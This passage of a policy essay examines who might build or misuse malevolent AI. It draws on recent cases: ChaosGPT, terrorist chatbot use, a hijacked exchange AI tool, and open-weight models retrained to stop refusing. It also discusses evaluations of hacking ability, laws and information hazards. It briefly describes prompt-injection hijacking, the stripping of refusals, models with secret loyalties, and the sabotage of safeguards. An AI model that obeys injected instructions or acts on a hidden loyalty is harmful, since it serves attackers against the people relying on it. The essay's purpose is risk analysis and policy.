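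The agents of 2026 are far more capable than ChaosGPT was. In Anthropic's badly configured tests, Claude Mythos 5 accidentally did more damage than ChaosGPT did on purpose. A person who gave such an agent ChaosGPT's goals could therefore expect it to do more damage than ChaosGPT did, if the model complied. A company's model might well refuse, as ChaosGPT's helper agent did in 2023, but an open-weight model is easier to retrain until it stops refusing.

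### Terrorists with chatbots

Terrorists with more ordinary aims now use AI regularly. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The count excludes propaganda, which would make it much larger. In one recent case, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI to plan it.

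The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Islamist insurgent group. She found that both of its main factions used AI to help with weapons, planning, security and reviews of past missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026). One former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). ICCT reports that jihadist groups train their regional affiliates to use these tools and find it easy to get round the safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 AI models, and a third of the models gave useful help.

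The interviews record the memories of 27 people who had left the group, so it's hard to check how much AI improved its attacks. A fighter may credit a chatbot with something he would have worked out anyway. But the interviews are good evidence that an organised and violent group adopted AI quickly, and of how it did so. Boko Haram used widely available products for the same reasons a business does. A fighter who already has murderous aims needs correct answers from an AI and has no use for one with murderous aims of its own.

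This may matter for people who do want mass destruction. Aum had money and volunteers but lacked practical know-how, and the fighters Juelich met thought AI had given them some. Explosives are much easier to make than biological weapons, so their experience doesn't show that a chatbot could have made Aum's programme succeed.

### Criminals and states

In October 2026, OpenAI disrupted two state-linked influence campaigns by banning accounts run by Russian and Iranian operators, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets,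 but the operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

The operators used an ordinary chatbot as a writing assistant, and most of the deception was traditional. The evidence is biased because OpenAI can only catch people who use its products. A government that trained its own propaganda model would not appear in such a report. Cases that AI companies disclose are therefore good evidence of misuse but almost useless for estimating how many malevolent systems exist.

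The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 is a more complicated case. The FBI blamed North Korea, which would put the thieves in three categories on the 2016 list: governments, criminals and black hats. They prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted by The Jerusalem Post in November, thought the hijacked tool was the only new part of the attack, since none of the other steps needed AI.

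Hijacking lies between misuse and building. If the thieves tricked the tool into following their instructions, its aims did not change, and they only misused it. If they altered it so that it worked for them from then on, it became a malevolent AI in the narrow sense, though its aim was only theft. The hacker in Yampolskiy's medical example had to gain access to the system's objective, but many modern AI tools follow written instructions, so an attacker may need only to get them to read his own.

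North Korea's theft also shows how little a criminal gains from an AI with general malice. The thieves took an enormous sum with a tool that the victim had built, paid for and trusted. Training a malevolent AI for the theft would have cost them money, and Binance would not have given it access.

Autonomous weapons aside, the known acts of criminals and states are mostly misuse and hijacking of AI. ChaosGPT is the clearest example of a malevolent AI that someone set up and ran in public.

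### What it costs to train a model and to alter one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which very few companies can afford. FJehn names OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek as the biggest of them, and argues that people with this much power are a greater danger than terrorists because they endanger everybody for profit, even though they don't want to ruin the world. This argument is about recklessness and doesn't suggest that any of these companies wants to build a malevolent AI.

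Altering an open-weight model costs far less than training a leading model. Domingues and colleagues altered an open-weight model more than 100 times for a single paper comparing kinds of misconduct. They would hardly have done so if each alteration had cost even a thousandth as much as training a leading model. The largest open-weight models cost more to alter, because even running one takes several expensive chips, but a small company or a well-organised gang could afford it.

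The table shows which of Pistono and Yampolskiy's actors could plausibly take each route.

| Route | What it takes | Actors within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model | Hundreds of millions of dollars, scarce chips, a large expert staff | Governments and militaries with a strong AI industry, the richest corporations, a villain who runs one of these |
| Alter an open-weight model | Examples of the desired behaviour, some programming skill, a modest budget for chips | All of the above, plus black hats, organised criminals, safety researchers and a cult with a few programmers |
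| Use or hijack someone else's system | An account, or a way to deceive or break into the system | Everyone on the list, including a depressed person acting alone |

Risk deniers are unusual because some of them work for the companies in the first row. Those people already have the means to build malevolent AI but don't wish to.

The middle row covers more groups than it did in 2016, when there were no general-purpose open-weight models to alter. The best open-weight models are now only some months behind the leading private ones. A cult with Aum's members and a few competent programmers could make one of these models hostile without needing Aum's money.

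However, retraining a model to be hostile does not make it more capable. The result can do roughly what the original could. Everyone else has the original too, and companies have better models that they have not published, so someone who starts from a published model gets a system weaker than the best ones their opponents have. It could still do serious damage, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while defenders have to find them all. But this is a different threat from the one Pistono and Yampolskiy feared, a malevolent superintelligence that would outwit all of humanity.

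### How the odds combine

FJehn describes a model by Sandberg and Nelson that helps to compare weak actors with strong ones. It concerns biological attacks, in which an attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as having the idea, making it work, avoiding arrest and expanding to a global scale. Each step is harder for people with few resources. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that powerful actors are more likely to complete every step, even though weak actors are far more numerous.

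Suppose, for example, that a plan has five steps, and that a lone attacker has a 20 per cent chance of completing each one while a state has a 90 per cent chance.

| Attacker | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five | Lone attackers needed to match one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 90 per cent | 59 per cent | |
| Lone attacker | 20 per cent | 0.03 per cent | About 1,850 |
| Lone attacker with better tools | 40 per cent | 1 per cent | About 58 |

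If tools double the lone attacker's chance at each of the five steps, he becomes 32 times as likely to succeed overall. This is the best argument for taking individuals like Bartkus more seriously in future, since general-purpose AI might help a little with every step of a plan. The example exaggerates the weakness of individuals by treating all lone attackers as equally poor at everything. A few would be good at most of the steps, and those few account for much of the danger.

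It also leaves out whether anyone wishes to carry out the plan. A state that would complete it 59 per cent of the time adds nothing to the risk if it never tries, and states hardly ever want extinction. But if the aim is lasting domination, several past rulers would have tried, and the first row of the table is the one that matters. Kallenborn and Ackerman make the same point about terrorists. If a permanent worldwide dictatorship counts as a catastrophe, there are considerably more possible culprits, and one of them might release a superintelligence that he believed shared his ideology.

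They thought the danger from terrorists depended on what it took to build a superintelligence. If it took a huge data centre, terrorists would struggle to get one, but if a laptop and an internet connection were enough, many could build a superintelligence. Even if a data centre were necessary, a radicalised computer scientist who already worked at one might need little else. Terrorists would also ignore any safety guidance that responsible builders followed.

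A terrorist who could not build a superintelligence might still be able to sabotage the safeguards around somebody else's. Kallenborn and Ackerman call such an attack an existential spoiler, because it stops other people from preventing a disaster. It would take some technical understanding, but much less than building the system, and many terrorist groups could probably find someone with enough skill. The timing would be difficult, since removing a safeguard matters only if the system behind it is dangerous and nobody replaces the safeguard in time. The attacker would also be relying on someone else having accidentally built a misaligned AI that would kill people once the safeguard was gone.

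They judged the risk of terrorists destroying humanity to be extremely low in the near to medium term. In 2023 they put the immediate risk from a superintelligence at zero, because none existed. They expected the risk to jump when somebody built the first one and to keep rising as knowledge of how to reproduce it spread. The speed of that rise would depend partly on how long the makers kept the first one to themselves. At the recent pace of open-weight releases, a cult or a gang might have to wait only months to get one.

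## Whether oversight, openness and law would stop a malevolent builder

Cults and gangs that hope to use a powerful open-weight model depend on somebody publishing one and on their use of it going unnoticed. In 2016 Pistono and Yampolskiy stressed that such people would benefit if no qualified experts reviewed the project and its makers kept it secret. They presented both conditions as mistakes that careless developers also make, so correcting them might prevent accidents as well as deliberate harm. They implied two remedies, a worldwide board of experts and open software. Yampolskiy had already called for criminal law in his taxonomy.

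### A board of experts

Governments ban or severely restrict some research, such as human cloning and the development of biochemical weapons, and Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted similar control over AI. A board of AI experts would evaluate each research proposal and decide whether it concerned ordinary AI or might lead to artificial general intelligence. They thought the board was very unlikely to prevent an uncontrolled general intelligence, but expected it at least to slow the work. They also assumed that some country would stay outside any treaty on the subject.

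The board would judge how powerful a system might become and ignore what its makers wanted. Yampolskiy had argued that research on artificial general intelligence is unethical whoever does it, because the machines could make people unnecessary and might suffer. A board that took this view would reject a well-meaning professor as well as a doomsday cult, so it would not have to guess anyone's motives. But it would probably approve a modest system that somebody wanted for fraud or murder, because the system would count as ordinary AI.

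A malevolent builder would also have no reason to submit a proposal, so the board would have to find builders who had not applied. They are easiest to find when they are training a leading model, because inspectors can look for the chips and the staff. Retraining a downloaded model leaves far fewer traces. The board might therefore restrain a corporation, or a military whose government cooperated, but it would do little about a gang. It would also struggle with an executive or head of government who could pressure the reviewers.

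No such board exists in 2026. Government institutes do test some models, but they cannot forbid a release. Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but Moonshot still published the weights.

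Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose an American agency with much stronger powers. It would monitor the most advanced systems from development onwards, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. This scheme is close to the 2016 proposal, except that it covers one country and would check the system itself as well as the plan for it.

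### Open code and open weights

Pistono and Yampolskiy blamed closed software for much of the danger. They argued that a malevolent group could develop a proprietary system in almost total secrecy and cite trade secrets or national security if anyone asked. They also appealed to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its enemies know how it works. They called closed software and hardware unethical, but thought a worldwide ban extremely unlikely. They welcomed OpenAI, then a new non-profit, as a promising step, though it now keeps the parameters of its best models private.

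In the same passage they conceded that open code would also help less skilled people corrupt a safe system, and that it was unclear how to prevent this. They suggested that openness might still be better on balance, because historically more people have wanted to repair software than to do damage with it.

This argument works better for ordinary programs than for today's AI models. Programmers can read source code and find a malicious instruction in it, but a model's weights are numbers, and nobody can find a hidden aim by reading through them. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is in the class with about 3 trillion weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Repairs are also less useful, since a person who wants a harmful model will not install them.

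There are better arguments for open weights. Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal activity and retrain it, which is how they learned much of what they know about emergent misalignment. Testers who could only prompt models failed to find secret loyalties. Open weights also make it harder for one executive or head of government to be the only person with a capable AI.

Another argument is that open models add little danger as long as they are weaker than closed ones. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, tested this on gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company released that month. The researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks related to creating threats and letting it browse the web, and in hacking, using competition exercises. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI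 model that was itself below the level of biological capability the company classes as high.

This was a sensible test because it measured what hostile users could turn an open model into, not just how the model behaved on release. But it measured ability without giving the model harmful aims, and it compared models from mid-2025. Every new release needs a new comparison, since a later open model may be much stronger.

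Early in 2025 the UK institute estimated that open models were six to ten months behind closed ones, but it has since cut that estimate to between four and seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even a short delay has some value if defenders use it to fix flaws found by the best closed models. But nobody can recall published weights, so a company can't block people who misuse them as it can with a hosted model. The institute therefore warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

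Kimi K3 was well behind on the hardest tasks. TechInformed reports that in 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average. However, the testers had switched off the American closed models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions, so a criminal may prefer a weaker model that does what he asks to a stronger one that refuses.

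### What Moonshot removed

In October 2026, Moonshot tried a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, then released the model openly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
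|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 per cent |

With the cuts, the released model failed on 19 per cent of tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5 per cent. But it still solved far more than K3 had three months earlier, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to increase. On a test of AI coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4.

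The table also shows why one company's restraint may achieve little. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro inadequate can use DeepSeek's model instead, so the cuts would matter much more if every publisher of strong open models made them. The cuts also hinder defenders, who need the same skills to find flaws before attackers do.

Someone altering a model would find it harder to restore missing knowledge than to remove a habit of refusing. They can train a model to stop refusing with fairly few examples, but to restore knowledge they have to supply it. It is unclear how much protection this gives, because OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss shows that developers can use further training to increase a model's abilities in a chosen field. Removing knowledge also does not address malicious aims, and someone who wants a model to defraud or manipulate people may not need it to exploit software.

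The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, co-wrote it. The paper ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong, more than the 2016 paper offered.

### Whether building one is a crime

Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that very little could be done to prevent malevolent AI until creating it on purpose was a crime. As of December 2026, no country appears to have a general law making it one. Britain has come closest, with offences that cover two kinds of harmful tool.

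Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a program, data or an online service that generates fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company directors who consent to the offence, or connive at it, are guilty too. Makers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people creating images of someone without that person's consent.

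The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence covering tools that generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It covers possession of these tools as well, but ministers had not brought it into force by July 2026. According to *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, the offence includes AI models optimised to create this material. A person who retrains an open-weight model for this purpose would therefore commit a crime before producing any images. For this one kind of harm, the offence is very close to what Yampolskiy wanted.

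Older laws apply to some other builders. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits making a program intended for breaking into computers, which would cover an AI system built for hacking. Yampolskiy's remark that little could be done was therefore too pessimistic about the kind of malevolent AI most like the malware he had studied.

The makers of general-purpose AI are much harder to prosecute. According to Just Security, criminal law usually requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, and a developer can plausibly say that he did not foresee what an unpredictable system would do. To convict him of helping someone else's crime, prosecutors generally have to show that he specifically intended to further it, which is difficult when the tool has many legitimate uses. These obstacles should protect a malevolent builder much less, because he does intend the harm, though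 prosecutors would have difficulty finding evidence of his intent.

Under the law on intimate images, the test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the tool was made to generate such images, so a denial is not enough to escape conviction. The test works because a generator of this kind is usually easy to recognise, but a general-purpose model with a secret loyalty looks like any other model until it acts on that loyalty.

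The European Union's AI Act, the best-known general law on AI, bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It also puts duties on companies and punishes breaches with fines. But it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out much of what the first two groups on the 2016 list might build.

The EU AI Act's requirement to report incidents is also narrow. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists what counts as a serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI doubts that the Hugging Face incident qualifies, because "property" here seems to mean physical objects. If so, an AI system could break into a company's computers without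 causing a serious incident under the Act.

Proposals for new crimes mostly concern how powerful a system is. The table compares them with the laws already passed.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it punishes | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, fake intimate images | In force | Making, adapting or supplying a generator | 3 years |
| *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, child abuse images | Passed, not in force in July 2026 | The same, and possession | 5 years |
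| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Banned practices and breaches of company duties | None, it relies on fines |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, United States | Before Congress | Developing or deploying a superintelligence | 20 years |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, United Kingdom | Before Parliament | Developing a system able to override the authorities | Not settled |

Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum sentence in their bill to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills of this type very rarely become law. Under both bills, prosecutors would not have to prove malice, only that someone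 had developed a superintelligence. However, neither bill would ban building a weaker system for a harmful purpose.

*Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) describes a plan by Florida's attorney general to hold companies criminally responsible when their chatbots take part in crimes. The plan would pressure ordinary companies, but a cult with its own model has no reason to care about it.

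### What a general offence could do

A law against malevolent AI in general would need a definition of malevolence, and Yampolskiy showed how hard that is with his example of Islamic State and the West. It would probably need an exception for armed forces, which would excuse the builders Yampolskiy mentioned first. It would also need one for safety researchers, who now routinely train misaligned models. The British Act offers a pattern for such exceptions, since makers can defend themselves by proving that they acted to prevent or detect crime. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* also describes a minister's power to let organisations possess abuse-image generators to test what models can do.

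The threat of prison would deter some of the people on the 2016 list much more than others. Corporate executives and most criminals have a lot to lose, but a suicidal person or a cult awaiting the apocalypse has little, and a dictator controls the prosecutors. Against a cult, a law would mainly help by letting police make arrests before anyone died. Japan passed a law specifically against making sarin only in April 1995, a month after Aum Shinrikyo used it on the Tokyo subway.

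Police can only make an early arrest if they notice something, so a general offence would work best against groups large enough to have defectors, unhappy relatives or neighbours who complain. These are also the groups that could do the most with an AI system.

### Whether to publish the list at all

Pistono and Yampolskiy might have helped the wrong readers by publishing a list of people who might build a malevolent AI and a description of the conditions that would help them. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines such hazards as risks that arise from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The summary *Types of information hazards* describes several of his categories. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. An attention hazard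 comes from drawing attention to something that people could already have known.

The list of eleven builders contains no dangerous data, and a doomsday cult already knows that it wants the end of the world. At most the list is an attention hazard. That is a real concern because the title of the 2016 paper attracted press coverage, but there is no known case of anyone using the paper to build a harmful system.

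Pistono and Yampolskiy left out details that would be "useful to malefactors, not obvious, and not quickly fixable". Read strictly, this means they withheld a detail only if it met all three conditions. They could still publish a useful detail that was obvious, which ignores attention hazards, or one about a flaw that could be fixed quickly, which is normal in computer security.

They did not follow the rule very well in one place, where they discuss how a group might prevent the creation of an oversight board. They could call the discussion obvious because it relies on familiar political disputes, but nobody could quickly fix the weaknesses it describes in public debate and international politics.

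The comparison with security research works best for flaws that one company can repair. If a researcher finds a way to make a hosted chatbot misbehave, he can tell the company privately, wait while it fixes the only version customers use, and then publish. Other companies learn from the flaw, and criminals gain little. This process fails for open-weight models, because the old version stays on every computer that has it. The comparison also fails for the list of possible builders, because knowing that a government might want an AI to control its people does not give anyone a repair to install.

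Defenders probably gain more than attackers from a list of motives, because attackers already know their own motives, while a legislator or an AI company may not have considered them. Yampolskiy made this case in his popular essay, saying that anticipating types of attack would give researchers a chance to develop safety mechanisms. The balance is different for a working method, because an attacker could use it at once and a legislator could not.

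Torres put the dilemma into the title of a 2018 paper, *Agential risks and information hazards: An unavoidable but dangerous topic?* According to FJehn, Torres tried in work from that year to catalogue every kind of agent who could destroy the world, on purpose or by accident. Torres also urged more concern about people who express omnicidal beliefs as dangerous technologies become easier to obtain. The topic does seem unavoidable, because it is hard to see how anyone could watch for such people without describing them. The main question left is how much detail to give.

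In *Informational hazards*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one side argues that it is hard for further publication to make the situation worse, because scientists have already published the genomes of pandemic flu strains. The other side strongly disagrees that catastrophic information is easy to get, citing Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has argued that weapons programmes had great difficulty making usable weapons even when they already had a viable pathogen.

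The reply is more convincing, given how Aum's biological programme went. But it also suggests that general warnings do little harm, because what malevolent groups lack is practical skill. The riskiest publications are those that supply a great deal of that skill, such as the weights of a capable model, and a paper about malevolent AI supplies hardly any.

Companies now often publish test results for a dangerous version of a model without releasing that version. OpenAI reported how gpt-oss performed after it had deliberately made the model more dangerous, but released only the ordinary version. Moonshot published the hacking score of the full Kimi K3.1 Pro but released a weaker version.

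A drawback of this practice, which Pistono and Yampolskiy would recognise, is that the company decides in private what is too dangerous to show. A company with a malevolent chief executive could use danger as an excuse to hide anything. Companies could avoid most of this problem by showing withheld findings to outside experts in confidence. Reviewing those findings would also be a more realistic job for an expert board than reviewing every AI research proposal in the world.
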